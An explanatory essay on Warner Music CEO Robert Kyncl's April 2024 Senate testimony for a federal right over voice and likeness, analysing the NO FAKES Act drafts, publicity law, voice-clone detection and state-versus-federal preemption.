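# Robert Kyncl's April 2024 Senate testimony for a federal right over voice and likeness

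## The hearing, the draft bill and the law in April 2024

Robert Kyncl is the chief executive of Warner Music Group, one of the three largest record companies in the world. On April 30, 2024, he testified before the US Senate's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property and asked Congress to give every person an enforceable federal property right in their own name, likeness and voice. The subcommittee wanted advice on a draft bill called the NO FAKES Act (short for "Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe"). The bill concerned digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance, showing something the person never performed. A voice clone is a digital replica of a voice, made by an AI model trained on recordings of the speaker or singer. A deepfake is the everyday word for a replica made without the person's consent.

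He had spent most of his career on the other side of the music industry's quarrels with technology companies. According to Warner Music Group (2022), Netflix hired him in 2003 for its DVD-by-mail business, and he helped to launch its streaming service in 2007. In 2010 he moved to YouTube, where he became chief business officer and oversaw its partnerships with creators, musicians and media companies. Kyncl (2024), in *Written Remarks for the Record*, counts 12 years at YouTube and eight at Netflix before he joined Warner in January 2023. (Warner's own release counts seven at Netflix.)

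That history affects how much weight to give his testimony. YouTube has a system that recognizes copyrighted recordings when users upload them, and Kyncl oversaw the company's dealings with the owners of those recordings, so he knows firsthand what a large platform can do about unwanted material. But that system looks for copies of a known recording, and a voice clone is a new recording. He also has a stake in the issue, because Warner employs the people who send complaints to platforms, and the draft bill would have let record companies sue over clones of their artists.

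Five other witnesses testified alongside Kyncl. Tahliah Debrett Barnett, the British singer and actor who performs as FKA twigs and records for Warner, wanted artists to control any copy of themselves. She had built an AI version of her own voice and had found songs online that she never made. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 performers and media workers, supported the bill but asked for a time limit on contracts that sign the right away. Ben Sheffner represented the film studios of the Motion Picture Association, which would accept a narrow law if it left filmmakers free to portray real people. Graham Davies, who represented the music streaming services of the Digital Media Association, wanted whoever makes a fake and first releases it to be liable. Lisa Ramsey, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thought the draft was too broad and too vague for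 the First Amendment but could be fixed. In Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono asks whether any of the six witnesses thinks Congress need do nothing, and none says yes.

### "Heart on My Sleeve" and the limits of copyright

The song that brought voice clones to Congress had come out a year earlier. On Saturday, April 15, 2023, a TikTok user called Ghostwriter977 posted "Heart on My Sleeve", with AI-generated vocals in the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. By Monday it had more than 15 million views on TikTok and 600,000 plays on Spotify, NCC News reported. Neither singer had known of the song before its release, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024). Spotify and Apple Music quickly removed it, but it was still on YouTube and TikTok on Tuesday morning, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Fake AI-generated Drake/the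 Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023).

Four senators released the NO FAKES draft that October, and their announcement cited the song as an example of the problem (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Tillis announce draft of bill*, 2023). Davies took a calmer view at the hearing, saying that the streaming services had had no trouble removing this kind of material quickly.

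Universal Music Group, the record company of both singers, called the song a breach of copyright, but copyright law fit that complaint poorly. Copyright in a sound recording covers the particular sounds that someone captured, and section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act leaves everyone else free to record new sounds that imitate them. Hiring a soundalike therefore does not infringe, and neither does the output of a voice clone, however exact the resemblance, because the audio is newly generated. Universal also objected to the training of AI on its artists' music. That complaint concerns copying recordings to build a model, and it would not help a singer whose voice someone had cloned without infringing any recording.

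A court has since applied the rule to AI. Two voice actors, Lehrman and Sage, sued the company Lovo over clones of their voices, arguing that the new audio reproduced the pitch, timbre, cadence and breathiness of their recordings (Crowell & Moring, *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context*). The law firm Fredrikson (2025) reports that the court rejected the claim because copyright does not protect a voice itself or an imitation of its characteristics.

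### The right of publicity

The right of publicity is the body of law that deals with a person's voice. It is state law, and it lets people stop others from using their identity, mostly for commercial purposes. Sheffner (2024) says in *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner* that in virtually every state you can sue a company that puts your face on a billboard, a cereal box or a coffee mug without permission, whether it used a camera or an AI model.

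Film biographies are usually treated differently, because the First Amendment protects films, books, news and songs more strongly than it protects advertising, and many state statutes exempt such works outright. Where a statute has no exemption, the courts tend to reach the same result, though sometimes slowly. The actress Olivia de Havilland lost a California case in 2018 over her portrayal in a television docudrama. A convicted murderer in New York lost a similar case after eight years of litigation, during which a judge temporarily barred the broadcast. Such delays help explain why the studios want exemptions written into statutes.

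The right of publicity is not limited to advertising, as Ramsey pointed out. In 1977 the US Supreme Court allowed Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, to sue a broadcaster that had shown his entire act on the news. California's highest court has applied the right to a lithograph of the Three Stooges. Sheffner reads the Zacchini case narrowly, as protecting a whole performance rather than an identity. Even on his reading, it is the closest match in the older law to the complaint about "Heart on My Sleeve", that listeners get what sounds like a performance without the performer receiving anything.

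A cloned song does not fit well into the traditional scheme, because it trades on someone's identity, as the billboard does, but songs are protected. Some states had begun to fill the gap. Tennessee, for example, had just enacted its ELVIS Act, which Kyncl praised. Sheffner told the senators that a federal law covering songs and films would create a new kind of right, and that "digital-replica right" would be a better name for it.

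### The October 2023 draft

The senators were considering a discussion draft, which sponsors release for comment before they formally introduce a bill. Chris Coons, a Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Thom Tillis, its senior Republican, had written it with Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar. The draft, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2023* (2023), is four pages long.

The draft bill protects every human being, "living or dead", famous or not. It defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated representation of someone's image, voice or visual likeness. The replica must be "nearly indistinguishable" from the real thing, a phrase the drafters left in square brackets because they had not settled on it. It must also appear in a sound recording or audiovisual work in which the person did not actually perform. The definition excludes human impressionists and, presumably,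 crude cartoons. It also excludes the use of a name alone, although Kyncl wanted names covered too.

The draft gives each person the right to authorize replicas of themselves and calls it a property right. It passes to heirs and lasts for 70 years after death, whether or not the person ever made money from their voice. During life, the owner may license the right, which means permitting a use while keeping the right. A license is valid only if the person had a lawyer and a written agreement, or if a union's collective bargaining agreement governs the deal. Tillis asked why anyone should need a lawyer or a union to license their own face. The clause is also loosely drafted. It begins with a "license" but then refers to an "assignment", which normally means handing over the right itself, so it is unclear how much a person could sign away.

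The speech exceptions cover replicas in

- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts;
- documentaries, docudramas and historical or biographical works that show the person as themselves;
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody;
- advertisements for any of these; and
- uses so small or incidental that they hardly count.

They apply however much a work dramatizes events, but "dramatization" is in brackets as well.

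Anyone who breaks the rule owes the injured party $5,000 per violation or the actual damage, whichever is greater, and a court may add punitive damages if the violation was willful and malicious, fraudulent or oppressive. Labeling the material as fake is not a defense. The person depicted can sue, as can anyone who owns or controls the rights. A company with an exclusive recording contract for the artist's services can also sue, which would allow Warner to bring a case.

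Two short clauses at the end of the draft set out how the right fits with other law. The first is headed as a preemption clause, which would normally mean that the federal law displaces state law on the same matter, but it preserves whatever rights a person already has under other laws. The federal right would therefore add to state rights. Sheffner and Davies both wanted it to displace them instead.

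The second concerns Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, and a sentence in the draft classifies it as a law of that kind. Platforms therefore could not use Section 230 as a defense against lawsuits over users' deepfakes, as they otherwise could in most cases, and their liability would depend on what the draft requires.

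### Strict liability, or only for those who know?

The two leading sponsors described platforms' liability under the draft differently. Coons said in his opening statement that a platform would be liable for hosting a replica "if the platform knows the person depicted did not authorize it." Tillis, while questioning the witnesses, called the draft "a strict liability bill in its current form". Strict liability means that a defendant has to pay even if it did not know of or intend any wrong.

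Each described a different half of the text, which creates two separate offenses. The first is producing a digital replica without consent, and the provision does not mention the producer's knowledge. The second is publishing, distributing or transmitting an unauthorized replica while knowing that it is unauthorized. In *Answers to Questions from Senator Tillis for Lisa Ramsey*, Ramsey (2024) likewise describes strict liability for the first and a knowledge requirement for the second.

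Suppose a fan types a request into a voice-cloning app, gets a new song in FKA twigs's voice and posts it on a streaming service. Under the draft, the fan is liable for producing a replica without consent, even if they believed she allowed such songs. The streaming service becomes liable only once it knows that she did not consent. Ramsey thought a court could also treat the company behind the app as a producer and hold it strictly liable for whatever its users ask for. The draft also rules out the defense that the company took no part in creating the replica. Ramsey proposed that such a company should be liable only if it knowingly encouraged its users to break the law.

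Kyncl's request was milder than the draft on this point, since he wanted consequences for AI developers and platforms that "knowingly" facilitate violations. So Coons's summary was accurate about platforms, and Tillis's label fits the people and perhaps the companies that make replicas. Neither description defines what counts as knowing for a platform. The draft has no procedure for a singer to notify a service of a fake, and no guarantee that a service will avoid liability if it removes the fake promptly.

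### The House bill, and what Coons wanted to know

Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, had introduced a House bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, on January 10, 2024. It would also create a federal right in a person's likeness and voice. Kyncl "strongly" supported it, whereas he thanked the senators for starting the discussion with their draft. Sheffner criticized the House bill as extremely broad and lacking adequate exceptions for lawful speech, and Ramsey thought the Senate draft handled exceptions better.

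The legal scholar Jennifer Rothman raised a more basic objection in *House's Draft AI Bill Risks Loss of Control over Our Own Voices*, on Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity. She argued that nobody should be able to own another person's voice, and that requiring a lawyer or a union agreement would do little to prevent such ownership. The Senate draft relied on much the same safeguards.

By the time of the hearing Coons and his colleagues had held dozens of meetings about their text and received, by his count, hundreds if not thousands of suggested changes. He hoped to introduce a finished bill the next month. (The sponsors were still at it two years later, when they introduced a revised version that the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn announced in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026).) He told the witnesses that the feedback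 had gathered around five questions, and asked them to be specific:

1. Should the bill include notice and takedown, the system in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act under which a platform avoids liability by promptly removing material after a valid complaint?
2. Do the exceptions strike the right balance with the First Amendment?
3. Is 70 years after death the right term, or should Congress shorten it?
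4. Should the federal law preempt similar state laws?
5. Should there be some process for people with little money and small losses to enforce their rights?

Coons put the first four to the witnesses himself that afternoon, and ran out of time before he reached the fifth.

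## Kyncl's case: the harms of voice clones and the four conditions he set

Kyncl spoke first that afternoon. In his written statement, he called name, likeness and voice the foundations of a person's individuality, "not simply data to be taken and used by others." He argued that artists should be free to work with AI on terms they accept, or to refuse to work with it at all.

Kyncl was not asking for a ban. Warner was already running AI experiments with YouTube and two music technology companies, Endel and LifeScore, featuring Sia, Charlie Puth and Roberta Flack. It was also working with the estates of two dead singers, Edith Piaf and the Costa Rican José Capmany, to recreate their voices with AI.

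### Four conditions

Kyncl's written statement lists four things he thought AI needed if it was to respect people's identities. He made the same four points in an op-ed that The Hill, a Washington newspaper, published on the day of the hearing. Its title was "Four Rules To Make Artificial Intelligence Work For Humans", according to *Singer-Actor FKA twigs & Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl Advocate* (2024) by the RIAA, the record companies' trade association.

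1. **Consent.** Using someone's name, likeness or voice to train an AI model, or to create output from it, requires that person's agreement.
2. **Monetization.** People grant these rights through licenses, on terms that the two sides negotiate freely.
3. **Attribution.** AI developers label and watermark what their models produce, and every distribution platform recognizes the marks. (An audio watermark is a signal that software can detect and listeners normally cannot hear.)
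4. **Provenance.** AI developers keep detailed public records of the material they trained on, so that people can enforce their rights.

Kyncl thought consent and monetization could not work at scale without attribution and provenance. Suppose FKA twigs licenses her voice to only one app, for a fee per song, and then a hundred songs in her voice appear on streaming services. Nobody can tell by listening which of them came from the licensed app. A watermark could identify the app behind each song, and training records could show whether another developer had used her recordings. Without either, she would not know who owes her money.

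At the hearing, Kyncl said that people can trace the origins of luxury clothing, cheese and wine, and should be able to do the same for intellectual property. Tracing the sources of a generated song is harder than tracing a cheese to its dairy, because the song generator may have been trained on millions of recordings, and a list of them does not show how much any one singer contributed to that song.

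The conditions also go well beyond the bill the senators were discussing. The draft regulates replicas, which are outputs, and does not require watermarks, record-keeping or consent for training. A company could train a model on everything twigs has released without breaking the draft's rules, provided nobody used the model to make a convincing copy of her. Kyncl did not separate these demands from the bill. When Senator Hirono asked the witnesses what they liked most about it and what they would change, he listed consent for training, record-keeping and watermarks among the things "it needs to contain". Rules on training would also help Warner because it owns recordings that it wants AI developers to license.

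### Three elements for a bill

Kyncl's prepared list for the bill itself was narrower, and much the same in writing and in his spoken opening:

- **An enforceable property right.** Each person can license the use of their likeness and voice, refuse it, and seek redress when someone goes ahead anyway. The written version includes names, which he left out when he spoke.
- **Respect for the First Amendment, without going further.** The bill should protect whatever speech the Constitution protects and stop there. In his spoken version, wider exceptions would be "loopholes that create more victims."
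- **Effective deterrence.** AI developers and platforms that knowingly facilitate violations should face meaningful consequences.

The trade magazine Music Week reported in *Warner Music CEO Robert Kyncl addresses US Senate hearing* that he had testified in support of the NO FAKES Act. Kyncl's own wording was more careful. He reserved his strong support for the House bill and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which seems sensible given that he still wanted changes to the Senate draft.

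### Harms to artists and to everyone else

Most of the argument about harm to reputation came from FKA twigs. The fake songs she had found online included collaborations with other artists. According to Iyer's transcript, she worried that a faker could change her lyrics or message, or pair her with someone she would not work with. A faker could also pair her with someone she did hope to work with, "and now the surprise is ruined". She thought corrections would not undo the damage, because the false story makes the front page and the retraction is small. In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Tahliah Debrett Barnett (FKA twigs)*, she wrote that offensive lyrics in a singer's voice could permanently alienate the singer's audience.

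She also described a leak, which I think is the clearest illustration of the gap Kyncl wanted to close.

FKA twigs told the senators that 85 of her unreleased songs had appeared online and that her label got them removed almost at once. Copyright covered the songs because they were her own recordings, and she doubted that the platforms would have acted as they did without the threat of liability. A fake twigs song doesn't copy a recording, so the label could not make a copyright complaint about one. She cited the leak to argue for watermarks, but it better supports the property right Kyncl wanted.

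Kyncl used himself as an example. He said his accent came from growing up in communist Czechoslovakia and added, "You can hear my voice, my identity in my voice." Someone with a clone of his voice, he said, could wreck his relationship with an artist or give the press false information about Warner, a publicly traded company. He also cited senators whose constituents could be misled, families who lose money to a clone of a relative's voice, people placed in pornography without their consent, and schoolchildren whose faces end up in humiliating scenes.

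Others at the hearing had similar stories. While union members were voting on the actors' contract that Crabtree-Ireland had negotiated, someone released a deepfake of him urging them to reject it. He said the deepfake misled tens of thousands of people. Ramsey was standing next to her father when he got a call from someone who sounded like her brother, asking for money to get out of jail. Coons cited a McAfee figure that one in four American adults had experienced an AI voice scam, though McAfee sells scam protection.

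A property right would help Crabtree-Ireland, whose video was on platforms that could have taken it down, more than the target of the bail-money call. That caller was already committing fraud, and the hard part is finding him. In his op-ed, Kyncl predicted a "halo effect" in which his rules would also curb misinformation, identity theft and hateful content, but that looks optimistic, at least for phone scams.

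### The revenue pool

When Coons asked how deepfakes would affect the music business in the long run, Kyncl answered that artists would be competing with themselves, because each streaming service has a fixed amount of revenue to share out. If fake twigs songs take some of that revenue, less is left for her real ones. *Statement of Graham Davies* (2024) says that about two-thirds of the services' revenue goes to music rights holders, and that services usually divide that money among them according to their share of all streams.

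The figures in this example are invented. A pool of $1,000,000 covers 100 million streams, so each stream earns one cent.

| | All streams | Her streams | Her earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fakes | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Fakes add 200,000 new streams | 100,200,000 | 1,000,000 | about $9,980 |
| Fakes replace 200,000 of her streams | 100,000,000 | 800,000 | $8,000 |

Whoever uploaded the fakes collects about $2,000 either way. If the streams are new, nearly all of that money comes from the other artists on the service, who each lose a little. If people play the fakes instead of her songs, it all comes from her, and she loses a hundred times as much as she would if the streams were new. Kyncl's mechanism is real, but the size of the loss depends mainly on how often people play the fakes instead of her songs, and he offered no evidence about that.

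### How much AI music, and how many clones

Kyncl also predicted that uploads would rise exponentially and make it harder for real artists to be heard. He was right that uploads would grow. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all deliveries on peak days.

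Listening to those tracks has grown far less. They account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts. Deezer does not pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent. If the 85% figure still holds, Deezer catches all the fraud, and the remaining streams add to total listening, the singer in the example loses between $15 and $46 of her $10,000.

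Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, which may be keeping the share down. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is not many, but the figure shows that listeners elsewhere are coming across this music. The German feature *KI-Songs fluten Spotify und Deezer* (2026) reports a similar influx on Spotify.

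All these figures cover AI music in general, including tracks with invented singers. Such tracks compete with twigs for streams without copying her voice, and the NO FAKES draft would not cover them. The best figure for clones of real singers comes from Sony Music, another of the three largest record companies, which has asked for the removal of about 260,000 AI fakes of its artists (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Sony Music will 260.000 KI-Fakes entfernen lassen*). The tracks imitate singers such as Adele, Harry Styles and Michael Jackson, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Sony busca retirar 260 mil canciones que imitan artistas con IA* (2026). The pace of Sony's notices doubled in six months, according to Qué!'s *Sony exige retirar más de 260.000 canciones con IA que clonan voces* (2026).

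That is a lot of fakes, though it equals only about three days of AI uploads to Deezer. The figure is also a count of requests, covers only Sony's artists, and leaves out any fakes Sony didn't find. It doesn't show how often people played the songs or what they would have played otherwise, so the size of the loss in Kyncl's argument remains unknown.

### Davies's reply

Davies thought the problem was smaller than Kyncl made it sound. He wrote in 2024 that there was no "epidemic of AI-generated voice clones climbing the charts". More than a year after "Heart on My Sleeve", no other clone had attracted nearly as much attention. He credited that song's quick removal to existing law and to the services' relationships with record companies. He also wrote that AI material was not reducing streaming revenue.

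Sony's count of removal requests shows that clones are now common, but it does not contradict Davies, who was writing about hits. His point about quick removal is weaker. Universal's request relied on an unauthorized sample in the producer's audio signature at the start of the song, according to a report in The Verge cited in Wikipedia's article *No Fakes Act*. Universal had a copyright complaint because the anonymous creator had included a piece of someone's recording, which a more careful creator would leave out. YouTube, which belongs to Davies's association, was also slower to remove the song than Spotify and Apple Music.

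Fast removal can also take down the wrong songs. In October 2026 DistroKid, which distributes independent musicians' work to streaming services, began pulling certain tracks while it faced a lawsuit from Universal. Smith (2026), in *DistroKid Extends Reply Deadline, Pulls Tracks Amid UMG Suit*, asks how many of those tracks were not AI music.

### Content ID and the trouble with voices

Kyncl argued that YouTube had already solved an easier version of the problem of scale with Content ID, its system for recognizing recordings. A rights holder supplies a reference copy of a recording, and the software reduces it to a fingerprint, a compact description of its sound. The software then compares new uploads with the fingerprints it has stored. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track it. Kyncl told Senator Blumenthal that AI needed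 the same framework "on steroids", with "many more shades of gray and much more speed."

Cloned voices are hard to identify reliably. A cloned song is a new recording, so it doesn't match the fingerprint of an existing one. Software has to measure how closely one voice resembles another, and someone has to decide how much resemblance counts as a match. Some people naturally sound alike, and good impressionists imitate their subjects on purpose. Even a small error rate would produce many false matches. In another invented example, if a service received 100,000 songs a day and the software wrongly linked one in 200 to a famous singer, there would be 500 false matches daily. A correct match also wouldn't show whether the singer had agreed.

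That is why Kyncl wanted watermarks, which could carry information about where a song came from. The other witnesses saw some use in them but doubted how far they would go:

- Ramsey said that people who impersonate others or make sexually explicit deepfakes would not use the technology.
- Sheffner called Content ID a great help against piracy, but said that a watermark does not stop people from passing a file on.
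- Crabtree-Ireland supported watermarking, but warned against expecting viewers to hunt through captions for a disclaimer.
- Davies pointed out that the music industry already struggled with the data attached to ordinary songs.

Blumenthal replied that he meant watermarks to complement a legal right, as Kyncl did. Davies had also objected in writing that services had no practical way to know which songs were AI-generated, let alone which had consent. The first part of that objection is out of date. Deezer's detector recognizes the output of the most widely used music generators and has tagged more than 14 million albums, but software still cannot determine from the audio whether a song had consent.

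### Why he wanted a law in 2024

Kyncl urged Congress to act that year, "before the Genie is out of the bottle", mainly because of the release of open AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Legislators can require a company to add watermarks or refuse certain requests, but they have no single company to regulate once thousands of people have their own copies of a model. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it also counts against his remedy, since people who run their own copies can often switch the watermark off.

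His other reason was the failure to protect personal data. Senator Blackburn said that Congress had got data privacy wrong and must not repeat the mistake with AI, and Kyncl agreed. He asked her to think of the spam in her inbox and imagine the same happening with her face and voice. He said that individuals could not manage that volume themselves and that existing law amounted to "whack-a-mole". Technology would have to do most of the policing, under a law that platforms could implement.

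### Warner's licenses with AI music companies

Congress did not pass a law that year, and Warner went ahead with licensing. Kyncl later summed up his approach as "legislate, litigate, license", according to Blunt Magazine's *Warner Music Group CEO Robert Kyncl Weighs In On AI*. In November 2025 Warner settled its copyright lawsuit against Suno, whose AI generates complete songs from a user's description, and reached a similar settlement with Suno's rival Udio. When it announced the deals, Warner said artists would choose whether to let users make songs with their voices.

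Suno released its licensed models on September 9, 2026, and said it would retire the old ones the same day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno trained the new models from scratch on licensed music and on data about which songs its users preferred. Suno has also committed to watermarking and fingerprinting, and it limits how many songs subscribers can download. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* reports that users can generate music inspired by the licensed work of "participating artists".

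In June 2026 Warner also acquired a tracing company, Sureel AI, which records how AI models use creative works and monitors voice clones, according to ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026).

On paper, this comes close to meeting Kyncl's four conditions, and Warner achieved it without a federal voice right. Suno negotiated because of a copyright lawsuit over training. A company with a large catalog of recordings can apply that kind of pressure much more easily than a voice actor or a schoolchild can. Such a lawsuit also doesn't settle claims over identity. On September 1, 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent.

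Some musicians say Warner has not met the conditions itself. According to Mixmag's *Warner Music asks court to throw out musicians' union lawsuit*, the American Federation of Musicians has sued the company over its AI deal, arguing that it offered artists no "compensation or credit" for the use of their music in training, and Warner has asked the court to dismiss the case. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* explains that the union wants musicians to be able to approve or reject AI uses of their performances, and to share in the money when labels license the recordings. The union's slogan, "consent, credit and compensation", is nearly the same as what Kyncl asked Congress to require of AI developers.

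## State law or a federal property right, and who would control it

Warner could pressure Suno with a copyright lawsuit, but a singer who wants to stop a clone of her voice usually has to rely on state law. Kyncl spent one sentence of his written statement on the point, calling existing law an "insufficient patchwork of inconsistent State laws". When Senator Klobuchar asked about the need for a national standard, he said that Warner deals with global platforms and that having to fight state by state to keep unauthorized material off them is "untenable". He didn't name a state whose law had failed to protect an artist.

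The table gives some of the missing detail on state laws as of July 2024, when Tennessee's took effect. Tennessee has the law Kyncl praised, much of the entertainment industry works in California and New York, and Wisconsin protects much less.

| | Voice | Non-commercial use | People who are not famous | After death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Real or simulated | Yes, if the publisher knows it is unauthorized | Yes | 10 years, then as long as commercial use continues |
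| California | Real voices by statute; some imitations under case law | Mostly no | Yes, while alive | 70 years, if the identity had commercial value |
| New York | Yes | Mostly no, with a narrow rule for replicas of dead performers | Yes, while alive | 40 years, for people who died after May 2021 |
| Wisconsin | Not in the statute | No | Yes | None |

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act) comes closest to what Kyncl wanted. It makes anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized voice or likeness liable, even outside advertising, along with anyone who supplies software whose main purpose is to make such copies. A record company can sue on behalf of its exclusive artists. Wisconsin's statute covers the use of a person's "name, portrait or picture" in advertising or trade, so a singer in Milwaukee would have to hope that a court would extend the state's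 judge-made common law to cover her voice.

Coons said at the hearing that state laws often focus on celebrities and leave ordinary people without a remedy. In these four states, living people don't have to be famous to sue. The bigger problem for ordinary people is that three of the four laws mostly concern advertising and merchandise, so they generally don't cover a teenager whose classmates put her face into a humiliating video. California and New York have separate laws against pornographic deepfakes, but those don't help her if the video isn't pornographic.

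A star's heirs may also have publicity rights under one state's law but not another's. Marilyn Monroe died in California, but her estate had maintained for tax purposes that her home was in New York, which recognized no publicity right after death. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that the estate was bound by that position, so it could not use California's law.

### Midler, Lovo and the reach of existing law

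Sheffner urged the senators to check first whether defamation, fraud, trademark or publicity law already covered the harm, and predicted that existing law often would. One of his examples was a dental plan advertisement that used an AI version of Tom Hanks. He is right about advertisements, and courts dealt with imitated voices long before AI.

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. California's publicity statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. But in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) a federal appeals court let her sue under California's common law, and a jury awarded her $400,000.

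The ruling protects professional singers with distinctive, widely known voices when someone deliberately imitates them to sell a product. It would help Drake if someone used a clone of his voice to advertise cars. It's less clear whether the ruling would help him against a song made with the clone, where the imitation is the product. It doesn't protect people whose voices aren't widely known.

Lehrman and Sage, the voice actors whose copyright claim over Lovo's clones failed, also sued under New York law. Neither was famous. They had each recorded scripts for strangers on the freelance site Fiverr, for $1,200 and $400, after assurances that the uses would be limited. They later discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled on which of their claims could go forward:

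- **Survived:** breach of contract, New York's publicity statute, the state's consumer protection law, and a copyright claim over the use of Sage's actual recordings.
- **Dismissed:** the federal trademark claims, and the copyright claim over the clones' new speech.

The ruling is good evidence for Sheffner, because it applied a New York statute written long before voice cloning to AI clones of little-known actors. But it helped the actors that Lovo was selling the voices commercially, that the statute mentions voice, and that they had messages they could present as a contract. A fan who clones twigs's voice and posts the song for free has made her no promise and may not be engaged in trade. Sheffner had hoped that trademark claims, among others, would fill such gaps, but the actors' trademark claims failed. The actors also haven't won yet, since the ruling only let their surviving claims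 continue.

Ramsey responded to the gap by pointing to the two older cases in which state law had reached beyond advertising. In *Comedy III*, the Three Stooges case, an artist had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the comedians. California's highest court asked whether he had transformed their likenesses into something new, and decided that he had mostly reproduced them. *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland* (2024) explains that the same test protects a comic book that turns real musicians into half-man, half-worm characters. A voice clone meant to be indistinguishable from the singer would probably do badly under this test.

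*Zacchini*, the human cannonball's case, is of limited help because it lets states create such a right but doesn't require them to. The law is hard to predict even where a right exists. Ramsey (2024) states in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that lower courts use at least five tests to balance publicity rights against free speech.

### Platforms and the case for a federal right

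Crabtree-Ireland shared Kyncl's "whack-a-mole" complaint and gave a legal reason for it that is stronger than anything in Kyncl's testimony on this point. Courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property applies to state publicity rights. The federal appeals court that covers California held in 2007 that the exception applies only to federal intellectual property law. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2021 that it also applies to state publicity law.

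A singer with a strong claim against an anonymous uploader may have no claim against the platform, depending on where she sues, because courts disagree about what a federal statute means. Better state laws can't resolve that disagreement, but Congress can by classifying a federal right as intellectual property, as the 2023 draft did.

In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office agreed with Kyncl that existing laws did not give enough protection, and it recommended a new federal one. It wanted the law to cover everyone, famous or not, and to penalize distributing a replica but not merely making one. It also favored notice and takedown for platforms. The Office disagreed with Kyncl about transferring the right, which it would have banned during a person's life. It would also have limited any right after death.

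States have passed their own laws without waiting for Congress. On January 1, 2025, Illinois began to protect people against unauthorized digital replicas, and California began to require consent for replicas of dead performers in films and sound recordings. Oddly, California's new rule gives the estate of a dead singer a clear statutory claim over a cloned song, while a living singer has to rely on older law. Arkansas added AI imitations to its publicity law in 2025, and New York tightened its rules on dead performers in December of that year. A bill before the New Mexico Legislature in 2026 would create a property right in voice and visual likeness much like the one in the federal bill.

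All this weakens the complaint that state law is inadequate and strengthens the complaint that it is inconsistent.

### Which state laws a federal right would displace

A federal right would not end the patchwork of state laws unless it preempted them. Davies, Sheffner and Ramsey all asked for preemption. In a written answer after the hearing, Davies (2024) warned that leaving state laws in place would make the inconsistency worse. Ramsey thought one rule would cut the cost of lawsuits, especially for musicians and small filmmakers, and stop people from choosing the state whose law favors them most. Kyncl asked for a strong federal law but never expressly asked for preemption.

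The difference makes sense because record companies would mostly be the ones suing. They need a right that works everywhere, which a federal minimum provides, and Warner benefits if Tennessee offers more protection. Studios and streaming services, which would mostly be defendants, want a federal maximum as well because otherwise they have to comply with the strictest state's law. Full preemption would also have overridden much of the ELVIS Act, which Kyncl had just praised. The Copyright Office likewise preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed.

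The sponsors have moved toward preemption, though not all the way. The October 2023 draft preserved state rights. The bill they introduced in July 2024 would have displaced much of the state law on replicas, and there have been two more versions since, as Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* recounts. The current text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), preempts state claims over digital replicas in "expressive" works such as songs and films, but spares

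- any state claim over a digital replica that existed on January 2, 2025;
- state claims that existed on that date over products and services that can make replicas; and
- state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever a state enacts them.

The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn describes this as preempting "future state laws", and Holland & Knight (2026) summarize it the same way. The cutoff falls one day after the new California and Illinois laws took effect, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also falls more than a year before the senators introduced this version, so some laws already in force would count as "future" ones. Arkansas's 2025 change is probably among them, at least for songs and films.

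A Nashville singer whose voice was faked in a song would therefore have both a federal claim and a Tennessee one. The singer in Milwaukee would have the federal claim, a large improvement on what she has now. A streaming service would still have to know the law of Tennessee, California, Illinois and every other state with an older rule. The bill would solve most of Kyncl's problem but less of Davies's.

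### Licensing a voice or selling it

Tillis asked Kyncl who should own the new property right. According to Iyer's transcript, Kyncl said that recording contracts range from full ownership of the copyright to distribution alone, and that they increasingly include likeness. He said this was for enforcement, because Warner's takedown staff need rights in the artist's name, image, likeness and voice to act for the artist. Tillis asked whether the new right should be fully transferable, and Kyncl said yes. When Tillis asked why a license wasn't enough, Kyncl answered that artists should be free to choose between transferring the right and licensing it.

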